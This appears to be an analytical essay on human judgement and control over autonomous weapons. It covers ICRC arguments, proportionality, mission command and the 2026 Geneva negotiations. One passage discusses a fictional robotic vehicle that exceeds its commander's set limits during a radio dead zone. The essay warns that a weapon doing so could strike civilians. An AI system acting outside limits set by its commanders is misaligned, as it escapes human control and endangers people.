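The ICRC accepts part of this reply. It treats an attack as beginning at activation, because a person cannot assess the weapon's targets after that. But it requires whoever activates the weapon to be able to foresee whether every strike that might follow would be lawful. Someone who releases a weapon against military vehicles without knowing what else could trigger it has decided to attack without judging whether the attack is lawful. The ICRC regards this as an indiscriminate attack and compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate to blind firing.

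Bo's argument makes it harder to say whose judgement is being exercised when an officer activates the weapon. Programmers set the software's basic parameters, and other workers label the data it learns from. The officer relies on all these earlier choices, perhaps without knowing about them. Commanders have always relied on other people's work, including that of intelligence officers and munitions factories, so this does not refute the reply. But an officer who cannot find out what the programmers and labellers chose has less information on which to base a judgement.

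States have not agreed that existing law already requires human judgement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the GGE's chair moved the words "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part of the draft on existing IHL obligations to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey later declared that the final report's references to control and judgement set no new standard beyond existing IHL. A government could agree with Turkey because it thinks IHL already requires human judgement, or because it thinks the words require nothing in particular.

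The argument that the law is addressed to people therefore shows that some person must answer the legal question, but not that this person must look at each target. For the latter claim, the ICRC relies on the nature of the question.

### Surrender and wounds

According to the ICRC, applying the definitions of a combatant and a military objective requires assessments that depend on context and values and cannot be reduced entirely to a quantitative formula. It says this is clearest when the target is a person, because people in war behave in more ways than any target profile could list, and their legal status can change within seconds.

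States have not agreed on a single way to surrender. Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic are among those that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States are among those that treat it as a wish to negotiate. A perfect sensor would detect the flag, but detecting it would not establish which meaning was intended.

The disagreement matters less for the person holding the flag than for the people nearby. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an authorised envoy who comes forward with a white flag to negotiate is also inviolable, so a machine that held its fire would be right on either reading. The soldiers in the trench behind the flag-bearer may also be protected if the flag means surrender, but they may still be lawful targets if it is only a request to talk. An attacker would want to know whether firing has stopped along the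 whole trench, what the two sides have said by radio, and whether this enemy has used white flags before.

In the ICRC's other example, a soldier who lowers a rifle to raise empty hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. This problem does depend on current technology. The two movements soon diverge, and a machine with a good camera that could wait a second or two would detect which way the barrel moved. The argument from restraint favours autonomous weapons here, since a human soldier in the open may not feel able to wait.

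A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy line to surrender and get medical care. Software that relied on a simple movement profile could classify the crawling soldier as an attacker. A sensor that measured pulse, breathing and blood loss from a distance would recognise the wounded better than a rifleman can, and the ICRC's argument would be much weaker against a weapon that used one.

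Even with better sensors, it would sometimes be hard to tell whom Article 41 protects. The article covers a wounded person who is incapable of self-defence, provided they abstain from any hostile act and do not try to escape. Medical readings would not fully settle whether a man with a shattered leg and a pistol in his hand can defend himself, or whether keeping hold of the pistol is a hostile act. Soldiers disagree about such cases too, so although the example shows that the rule needs interpretation, it does not show whether a person or a machine would interpret it better.

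Mistakes about the wounded are more serious when many weapons are used together. If a swarm cannot recognise people who are out of the fight, later strikes will hit soldiers whom earlier strikes have already disabled. The ICRC warns that this could leave no survivors and so breach Article 40, even if each weapon alone would rarely do so.

### The weapons thief

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who carries a crate of rifles out of a military base during a war. The law protects him from attack if he is stealing the rifles to sell for his own profit. But if he is taking them to help the enemy, he is directly participating in hostilities and is a lawful target while he does so. This case is harder for machines than surrender, because the thief may look exactly like the man helping the enemy from the moment he enters the base until he leaves it.

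Better sensors would not help, because the difference depends on the man's purpose and on who is waiting for the crate. A machine could come closer to an answer if it also had records of his phone calls, debts and family connections. It would then be doing an intelligence analyst's work, and its conclusion would be only as reliable as those records.

A human sentry can't read the thief's mind either. He can shout at the man, question him or telephone the guardroom, and a machine could do some of these things too. More importantly, when it is unclear whether the man is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to presume that he is, so a machine that never fired at people in such circumstances would comply. The United States is not bound by Article 50 but accepts a similar duty. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects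 are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

This is a good reply, but it works by having the machine hold fire in the hard cases. Weapons programmed this way would let every enemy agent with a crate walk past. An army might accept that at a remote depot, but not in a town where stolen rifles are killing its soldiers within hours. The machine would also need a rule for how much doubt is too much. A designer could let it fire only when its confidence exceeds 95 per cent, but the treaty sets no such threshold. The ICRC holds that the attacker has to assess whether the indicators are sufficient in each situation.

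Objects that become targets because of how they are used can raise the same problem. Soldiers sometimes take over ordinary utility trucks, and fleeing civilians drive the same models. By contrast, a naval weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. The argument from context is therefore weak against most current military uses of autonomous weapons, but much stronger against their use on people and on civilian objects put to military use.

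### Why recognising a type is not understanding a situation

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, offered diplomats in Geneva an explanation of these difficulties. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) starts with the military term "situational awareness", which means understanding an operation's environment in all its dimensions, including the political and cultural ones. Classification is a narrower task, in which a system assigns what its sensors detect to one of several categories that someone fixed beforehand.

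Suchman's argument depends on two meanings of the word "rule". A rule in a conventional program specifies exactly which conditions lead to which action. A rule for soldiers cannot be that exact, because nobody knows the exact conditions of a battle in advance. The soldier has to judge on the spot whether the rule was meant for the present situation. Suchman sees this vagueness as useful, because it lets one short instruction cover events its author never imagined.

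Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and Suchman writes that the 1949 Geneva Convention requires "common sense". Neither text contains a definition that an engineer could turn into a recognition algorithm. Sensors can establish that something is a human being, but the law also requires determining whether that person is an enemy combatant. In wars where fighters wear no uniform, that judgement depends on much besides appearance.

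Suchman also draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s. Parnas distinguished between software that correctly carries out its specification and software whose specification suits the conditions it meets. Simulated tests can check the first, but only repeated trials in conditions close to real use can establish the second. Suchman thinks such trials are impossible for complex lethal weapons. War adds to the difficulty because opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.

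Suchman bases this argument on evidence, not principle, so it has to be tested against later evidence. In 2016 she saw no progress in giving machines situational awareness and thought the problem was probably unsolvable. Engineers have since built systems that learn from very large numbers of examples, follow loosely worded instructions and combine text, images and sound. These systems recognise many things that nobody has defined, so the lack of an exact definition of a civilian is a weaker objection than it was. Even before these systems existed, one could reply that soldiers manage without such a definition.

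The argument still has force where labelling the training examples requires legal judgement. Most people could check whether a photograph labelled "tank" shows a tank, but labelling a video "direct participation in hostilities" means drawing a legal conclusion, often about a person whose purpose the video does not show. A system trained on such labels would reproduce the judgements of the people who made them, perhaps about another war. If those judgements were mistaken, or local customs were different, a high score on similar test videos would not reveal the problem.

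Suchman's argument applies to a perfect sensor, and to real systems that designers have tested mainly on how well they sort images, but not to a perfect assessor, which would have situational awareness by definition.

### Whether a machine can compute proportionality

Heller and other supporters of autonomous weapons already concede that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Writing the rule as a formula shows where the difficulty lies. Let *H* stand for the expected civilian harm and *A* for the anticipated military advantage. An attack would be unlawful if

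*H* > *k* × *A*

where *k* is the amount of civilian harm that one unit of advantage can justify. A machine that applied this test would need all three numbers.

Software is best at estimating *H*. Suppose a munition finds a radar beside a pumping station. The blast would probably kill two civilians. It would also have a one in ten chance of cutting off a town's water, which would lead to 30 more deaths. The expected number of deaths is 2 + (0.1 × 30), or 5. The ICRC holds that attackers must count such indirect harm if they can reasonably foresee it, however distant in time or place. But under the rule, *H* also includes injuries and damage to civilian objects, and no treaty states how many broken legs or ruined houses equal one death.

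*A* is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the war. For example, an air raid can make a radar more important. The advantage must be "concrete and direct", which excludes speculative gains. About a dozen states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, add that attackers should assess the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. Someone would therefore have to decide what counts as the whole attack before a machine could calculate *A*.

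The argument from proportionality would hold even if sensors were perfect, because no sensor could measure *k*, which expresses how much civilian suffering a military gain is worth. The treaty sets no value for *k* and requires only that the harm not be "excessive". Perfect information about the radar, the pumping station and the town would make the estimate of five deaths more reliable, but it would not show whether five is too many.

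Whether the argument also holds against a perfect assessor depends on whether there is a right answer to what counts as "excessive". If careful commanders would mostly agree about a given case, a machine could learn from their decisions and perhaps apply them more consistently than they do. The law professors Shany and Shereshevsky argue against autonomous weapons in *Programmed to Obey* (2025), but they accept that nobody can rule out machines that assess proportionality more accurately than people, judged by the best practices in the field. If careful commanders would disagree, there is no correct answer for the machine to find. The issue is then who has the authority to choose one, and calculating better does not give a machine that authority.

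Shany and Shereshevsky report that the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that any system of justice for human beings must rely on human reason, so nobody can delegate justice to an automated process. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti draw on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, to argue that war carries an obligation to exercise discretion. They think autonomous weapons cannot meet this obligation.

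A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that a commander could choose *k* before the launch, as in Wood's example of the command centre, where the limit is twenty civilian deaths for one target. The commander makes the value judgement, and the machine only estimates harm and compares it with the limit. This is a strong answer as long as the target's value stays the same. But if the army calls off the air raid that made the radar important, the limit set an hour earlier will be too high, and the machine will keep applying it unless somebody updates it.

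The absence of a formula also does not prove that people weigh these things well. A commander who cannot state a value for *k* still applies one, and another commander may apply a very different one to the same facts. But a person can give reasons for the choice and revise it when the facts change. A number fixed in advance also comes from a person, but it leaves out whatever that person did not foresee.

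### The freedom not to shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could have shot him but did not. He later wrote that he had come to shoot at Fascists, and that "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature. The soldier was a lawful target, and an accurate weapon that fired at every lawful target would have killed him lawfully.

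Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on this story, which they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. They assume that autonomous weapons can follow IHL at least as well as human soldiers. They object that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so soldiers and others in the chain of command are free to hold back. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile turns this permission into something like a standing instruction to attack.

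Other writers have based similar objections on compassion, but soldiers also feel anger and hatred, and a machine without feelings would be free of those too. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this problem by basing their objection on the soldier's ability to choose. In their view, it matters that a soldier can decline to shoot, whether out of pity, principle or a whim. That possibility also matters to the person targeted, who can still hope to live. Shany and Shereshevsky connect it with human dignity, which they take to include the belief that nobody has settled one's fate in advance.

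They also think autonomous weapons might make war much deadlier for soldiers without a single violation of IHL. Armies now use only part of the force that the law allows, partly because people hesitate, take pity or see no point in another death. Autonomous weapons could use all of that force against every lawful target, all the time.

This argument would hold even if a machine had perfect sensors and assessed lawfulness perfectly, as long as it fired whenever it found an attack lawful. But Shany and Shereshevsky accept that engineers might build a machine that sometimes spares lawful targets, and that this would weaken their case. They see few signs that states plan to build one. They add that the machine's mercy would itself be programmed, so its effect on the argument from choice is less clear. The man holding up his trousers might care less about where the mercy came from than about whether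 he could count on it.

A more serious reply is that a commander can show restraint before activating the weapon, by deciding not to launch it or by forbidding it to attack retreating troops. Artillery crews seldom see the people they kill, and a gunner several kilometres away would never have noticed the trousers. If the gunner's decision to fire satisfies the law, the commander's decision to activate an autonomous weapon might satisfy it too. The two decisions do differ, since the gunner chose a place and a moment while the commander chose only a kind of target. But Shany and Shereshevsky's premise that the law permits killing without requiring it does not show that the choice must remain open until the last second.

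Their argument is also weak on decision-support software. They hold that an officer who approves a machine's suggestions still exercises choice, even under heavy pressure to agree, because the officer keeps the formal power to refuse. Even the hurried Project Maven operators whom Schwarz and Renic describe would meet that standard, so although it would preserve the possibility of mercy, it would probably save few lives. Requiring real deliberation would protect more people, but it would also condemn much warfare that involves no autonomous weapons.

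Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that it is difficult to say that IHL as it stands prohibits autonomous weapons. One possible basis for a prohibition is the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where treaties are silent. They see a danger in relying on it, because if lawyers can expand the principle of humanity, they can also expand military necessity, and could use it to justify attacks that the law does not now allow. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on restraint against lawful targets relied on similar general principles, and key states and commentators largely rejected it.

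Shany and Shereshevsky find more support in human rights law. In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, interpreted the right to life as including a life with dignity. The committee said that states should not put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or peace, unless they have established that such use conforms with the right to life. International humanitarian law (IHL) normally takes priority on the battlefield because it is the more specific law. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that IHL does not cover this aspect of dignity, just as it largely does not cover privacy, so human rights law can fill the gap. They admit that states may not accept this, and that the committee raised difficult questions without answering them.

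Even if states accepted a requirement for human judgement, it would not be absolute. Shany and Shereshevsky allow that the benefits of a weapon that dramatically outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering could outweigh the loss of human choice. They would require the state that wants the weapon to prove this, preferably in its legal review under Article 36. Heller would accept a weapon that only matched human soldiers, but Shany and Shereshevsky would require an improvement large enough to make up for removing the last person who could decide not to shoot.

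## The case for human command through limits set in advance

The third position on autonomous weapons starts from the way armies already delegate decisions to fire. A general's orders usually pass through a colonel and a captain to a soldier several ranks below, who picks the target and can still decide not to shoot. Supporters of this position hold that a commander who sets detailed limits on a weapon in advance, including how many attacks it may make and what must make it stop, need not approve each strike.

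This position requires limits even on a weapon that recognizes targets well, because without limits on where it may go, the weapon would be under nobody's command. But the position is less demanding than the view that a person must judge each target. Whether it is demanding enough depends on how much the limits can achieve and whether a machine can take the place of the captain and the soldier.

### What the limits do

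Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition after mobile air-defence radars in a desert. The commander can restrict it to the signals of two military radar types, draw a boundary around its search area, set a timer and allow no more than two attacks. The commander can also have it crash harmlessly if it loses its position fix or receives a recall signal. These settings reduce the number of things the seeker can get wrong, although they don't make it better at telling one emitter from another.

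Let *d* be the number of civilian objects resembling the target that turn up per square kilometre per hour, *A* the search area in square kilometres, *T* the time in hours, and *p* the chance that the weapon attacks such an object when it meets one. The expected number of mistaken attacks, before any cap on attacks, is

*p* × *d* × *A* × *T*

If *p* is 0.02 and *d* is 0.05, a six-hour search of 20 square kilometres gives an average of 0.12 mistaken attacks per mission, or about one every eight missions. A one-hour search of 5 square kilometres with the same seeker gives 0.005, or one every 200 missions. The cap of two attacks hardly changes these averages, but it prevents a single fault from causing ten wrongful strikes in a row.

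The weak point is *d*, which comes from the commander's knowledge of the place. If relief lorries with similar transmitters drive into the smaller area and *d* rises to 1, the expected number returns to 0.1. Tight limits help somewhat, since a commander can predict who will be in a small area over the next hour much better than who will be in a province next week. A stopping condition helps only if the weapon, or a person with a working radio link, detects that the situation has changed.

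### From mission command to "meaningful human command"

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the position for military robots in general, including weapons. It proposes replacing the phrase "meaningful human control", long used in the debate on autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command".

The case for setting limits in advance is based on mission command, in which a leader states an operation's purpose, the result wanted and the risk to accept, and lets subordinates choose how to get there. The leader also assigns roles and responsibilities, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress. The approach goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, and the American, British, Australian, New Zealand and Canadian armies all say they follow it, though armies practise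 it differently. Australian doctrine, on which the argument mostly relies, treats control as narrower than command and concerned with carrying out orders.

Under meaningful human command, the commander would express an intent in a form that a machine can process, and the machine would work out how to achieve it within set bounds. It could also divide the task and delegate parts to other machines. Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" earlier, in 2023, for a more cautious scheme of "advance control directives". These would specify bounded actions for a range of scenarios, much as patients use advance care directives to tell doctors what to do.

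Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly supervises a system and can intervene in its actions. They draw four usual requirements from earlier reviews of the term: trained and well-informed operators, a means of intervening with enough time to use it, thorough testing for predictability and reliability, and accountability from design to decommissioning. Their own proposal also calls for training, testing and accountability, so the main disagreement is about intervention.

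Supporters of limits set in advance object to constant human intervention mostly on practical grounds. An enemy can jam a radio link, and a supervisor slows down a machine that an army bought for its speed. They find it paradoxical to field an autonomous system and then restrict it until a person can control it. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command, so a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use.

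The point about jamming is strong for a munition over defended territory, but it shows only that continuous supervision is sometimes impossible. That does not make an unsupervised weapon lawful. An army that cannot keep the communications link open can also tighten the weapon's limits or use a different weapon.

### The casualty and the fallen tree

A fictional story about an ambulance vehicle, not a weapon, illustrates the proposal. Enemy fire has left a soldier unconscious, and the threat from surface-to-air weapons rules out evacuation by air. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle aloud to get the casualty to surgery. The vehicle proposes three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the best hidden is steep and slow, and the third runs off-road under trees. The commander chooses the third and puts concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent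 to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its limit, so it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it fails because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overall intent was to save a life, stay under cover and avoid delay. The commander finds out partway through the detour and approves it.

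Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working properly, and a good sergeant would probably have done the same. The same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose the radar in the desert drives out of the search area while the link is down. A munition that relaxed its limits to complete the mission would follow the radar, perhaps into a village the commander had never assessed. Unlike the vehicle's limit, which protected a timetable, the munition's boundary is part of what makes the attack lawful.

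A designer could make some limits absolute and treat others as preferences, and the authors do want machines to act within certified bounds. But absolute limits reduce the weapon's initiative, which is what distinguishes mission command from detailed orders. Where a mistake would kill civilians, a careful commander would allow hardly any initiative.

### Which principles a machine can meet

Hepworth and colleagues compare their view with Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army. They and Bunker both consider whether machines can meet the principles that Western armies most often associate with mission command.

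| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, in the sense of confidence that it works |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, inside set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

A commander can become confident in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander, so there can be no mutual trust between them. The paper suggests that one-way confidence may be enough if the machine is reliable and people keep overseeing it. It also treats the detour as an example of a machine showing disciplined initiative, which means acting independently towards the commander's aim while staying within the commander's bounds.

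The paper bases its more favourable answers on the story and on recent advances in AI. The advances offer some support, since software can now follow loosely worded instructions. The story offers much less, because the vehicle understands its orders only because the story was written that way. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but have neither measured nor even defined the machine's side of shared understanding.

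The "yes" for risk acceptance is also too generous. Software can calculate the risk of a route or a strike, but accepting a risk to other people's lives means being answerable for it. In the story, the commander decided how much risk to take with the casualty.

### The missing captain

Mission command works because subordinates use their judgment to fill gaps in their orders. Suppose a captain is ordered to blow up a bridge and finds it crowded with refugees. If the captain knows the purpose is to delay enemy tanks, he or she may block the road a kilometre further on instead. The captain also has legal duties that no superior can remove. A soldier must refuse an order to shoot prisoners, and a court can convict both the soldier who obeys it and the officer who gave it. A general can delegate safely partly because the law also binds every subordinate.

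If a machine replaces the captain and the soldiers, no one between the general and the target has to ask whether the attack is lawful. Hepworth and colleagues want designers to give machines constraints that reflect the legal and ethical factors shaping a commander's decisions. Such constraints may prevent many unlawful strikes, but they do not provide a second person who can recognise that the order itself is unlawful.

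A supporter of human command can reply that a cruise missile has no legal duties either, and that the people who launch it have already assessed the attack. By that comparison, the commander of an autonomous weapon is in the position of a gunner, not a general. A general can leave much of the distinguishing of targets to subordinates, but a person who activates a weapon with nobody else between it and its targets has to decide beforehand whatever those subordinates would have decided on the spot. Tight limits may make this possible when the weapon searches for radars in a desert for an hour, but hardly when it hunts fighters in a city for a week.

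Hepworth and colleagues aim to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences rather than predict what it will do, which they think may sometimes be impossible. The ICRC, however, requires users to foresee the effects of an attack. The two positions are compatible if the limits are absolute. A commander does not need to know which radar the munition will hit if it can strike only military radars, only inside the boundary and at most twice, and if the commander has assessed what stands near any radar there. A preference for staying inside the boundary would not give the same assurance.

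The language of command can also mislead the people who work with the machine. The paper describes a hypothetical supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its programming, so the soldiers start treating it like the platoon's dog. The paper warns against this tendency but also suggests giving robots the equivalent of a rank. Soldiers might then expect a weapon to have a corporal's common sense.

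### American policy on "appropriate" judgement

The United States has had a policy of this general kind since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the United States explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgement can vary between weapons, types of warfare and the functions of a single weapon.

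The 2023 directive is stricter about limits than the ambulance story. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The munition whose target radar had driven away would therefore have to break off if its link was down.

Hepworth and colleagues describe the 2023 directive as the most commonly cited source for a definition of autonomous weapons. But it is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a new law, and it doesn't bind other countries. The word "appropriate" also lets the department decide how much judgement is enough. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several governments pressed the GGE in March for binding language that would require human judgement and control throughout a weapon's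 life cycle.

### How "human judgement and control" changed places

The GGE began 2026 with the draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), which kept the call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft also included a provision that states should not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that nobody could use lawfully, except for the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. Reaching Critical Will reported that when participants discussed the text in January, a few urged the chair to emphasise that people must always retain judgement and control.

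The chair circulated a draft final report in July and then, for the last session from 31 August to 4 September, proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The new text also said that people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that it will comply with IHL. A machine-made transcript from the United Nations (2026) records an afternoon of argument about these changes.

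In the old phrase the word "human" can describe both nouns, but in the new one it describes only judgement. Israel welcomed the change, arguing that readers might take the old phrase to require continuous control over a weapon in operation, although people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning, operating limits and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom thought the new word order better reflected how states control their forces. In its view, human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. The judgement that the law requires has to remain human, and measures of control then put it into effect.

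Pakistan objected that a text that mentioned "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself, when in fact people set every limit and make every judgement. Panama also preferred the original, and connected human control with establishing who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law. Belgium recalled that even the old phrase was a compromise for governments that had wanted "meaningful human control". China also wanted to restore the original order, because it considers judgement part of people's control over weapons, but it wanted to keep the statement that control need not be constant.

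Canada came close to the command position. It described judgement as what people use to decide how much control an attack needs, and whether that control should be direct or indirect, and exercised before the attack or during it. Bangladesh accepted the general approach but warned against letting indirect control become merely remote or procedural. Sri Lanka went further and called the word "indirect" a loophole that would let machines carry out attacks without active supervision.

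### Control of the weapon or of its effects

Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully. Finland observed that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack.

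Norway read the Irish proposal more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. Norway argued that a decision made before activation will sometimes be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 can require a new assessment when circumstances change.

By contrast, Israel said that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and that the text should state the legal result to achieve, not the process for achieving it. Pakistan also saw a danger in the chair's wording, under which a state could fulfil the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

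The ICRC's statement is some of the best support for the command position. The ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. People must instead control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. An artillery crew does this without steering the shell in flight. A commander could in principle do the same with an autonomous weapon by choosing the area, time and targets.

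Not every set of limits is sufficient. The ICRC's requirement refers to a specific attack, so a commander cannot meet it by approving a type of weapon in general. The ICRC also wanted the text to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, because an object that is a target only through its use, purpose or location is more likely to be civilian again by the time of the strike. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) repeated that recommendation and called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

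### A minimum or a menu

As in the 2025 draft, the measures for exercising control and judgement included a responsible chain of command, a human legal assessment, limits on scale, duration, area and targets, and a rule against changing mission parameters without a human's authorisation. People also had to be able to deactivate the weapon in time. The case for human command depends on roughly these limits, so it mattered a great deal whether states had to apply them.

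The ICRC considered all the measures necessary as a minimum, though their details could vary from case to case. Bangladesh wanted clear obligations and feared that phrases such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options. Israel described the measures as practical tools to use where appropriate. Australia and Canada also refused to treat them as compulsory in all circumstances. Australia added that control and human judgement are a means of complying with IHL, not a separate legal obligation.

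The American position was more demanding than Israel's. The United States said that three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of human command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It found the word "can" too weak, because people must limit a weapon's effects where the rules require it. But it wanted to require monitoring, redirecting or cancelling an attack only where this was feasible. It also described the assessment as covering likely effects, including civilian deaths and damage, not legal obligations. A commander who had estimated the harm would still have to decide whether it was excessive, and the list does not include that legal judgement.

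China objected to the limits on scale, duration and area, and proposed keeping only the limit on types of target. It also thought the rule on mission parameters could prevent people from reliably authorising a machine to make changes. Belgium worried that the rule was too loose because an employee of the manufacturer might approve a change, and wanted the person approving it to be someone operating the system.

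The chair had also removed a limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the removal, but Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the limit restored. The chair's supporters could argue that the term "scale" already covered the number of engagements. Norway accepted this but preferred an explicit limit, because requiring new authorisation after a set number of attacks is a practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with the commander's intent.

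### The report adopted on 4 September

By 3 September the chair had revised the draft again, deleting the paragraph against manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that day, the chair did so because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. It moved the paragraph on control and human judgement from 36 to 35 and the list of measures from 38 to 37. By the next evening, Turkey was citing the list's rule on mission parameters as part of paragraph 36.

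Before the text was adopted without a vote, the chair explained that the definition in paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed. The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets, as the United Nations transcript of 4 September shows. If personnel have identified a particular enemy formation themselves, they have determined a specific group. If a commander only limits the weapon to a class of targets, such as tanks, and it determines which ones to attack, it remains within the definition.

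Turkey put on record its view that the rule on mission parameters does not forbid autonomous functions, including those for navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human has already authorised. It also said that the word "must" reflects only obligations that each state already has, and that the text should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). News reports give the date as 5 September because the chair stopped the clock and the talks ran past midnight. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The adopted text keeps the September phrase "control and human judgement". The chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, and according to the UN transcript, it requires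 control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. The report also specifies how people exercise them and sets out related measures.

Human Rights Watch describes the scope more narrowly than the chair does, as IHL only. The difference could matter because Norway had understood "international law applicable in armed conflict" to include human rights law wherever that law applies during a conflict.

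Human Rights Watch adds that the final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Dropping predictability and reliability is a problem for the command position, because a commander who sets limits in advance has to know that the weapon will respect them. But according to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to anticipate.

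The text is not binding. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement, and that it and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important for compliance with IHL, but it wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for negotiations.

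### The Review Conference and its two-year mandate

The convention's members met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Seventh Review Conference. By September, 76 states had supported negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October a UN General Assembly committee had approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in support. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority could not impose a treaty on the rest.

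The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and the final negotiations lasted until after four in the morning on 21 November. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The parties agreed on "develop" instead.

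The GGE now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty. Any state that rejects binding limits can still block them in 2028.

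## How reliably weapons can recognise lawful targets

A commander who limits a weapon's area, time and targets still needs to know how often it will mistake a civilian object for one of those targets. The 2 per cent chance in the desert example was only an assumption made for the calculation. Researchers have measured error rates for some recognition software, and these vary widely with where and how they measure them.

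*The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (Winter, 2020) lists three abilities that distinction requires: observation, recognition, and judgement based on awareness of the situation. For example, a thermal camera that picks out a warm shape on a road at night, three kilometres away, has observed it. Software that identifies the shape as a certain model of army truck has recognised it. Deciding whether the truck is a lawful target still requires judgement, because a builder may have bought it second-hand, or it may be carrying wounded civilians to hospital.

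A better sensor improves observation directly. It also helps with recognition, since a sharper image has more detail to compare, but recognition depends just as much on the examples the software learned from. For judgement, a sensor can only supply more facts. Winter thought in 2020 that machines might already surpass people at observation and recognition, but that their judgement was far more limited, and concluded that using autonomous weapons with the technology then available would be unlawful. Software has since become much better at interpreting scenes, so that conclusion is out of date. Separating observation, recognition and judgement is still useful because most published tests measure only recognition.

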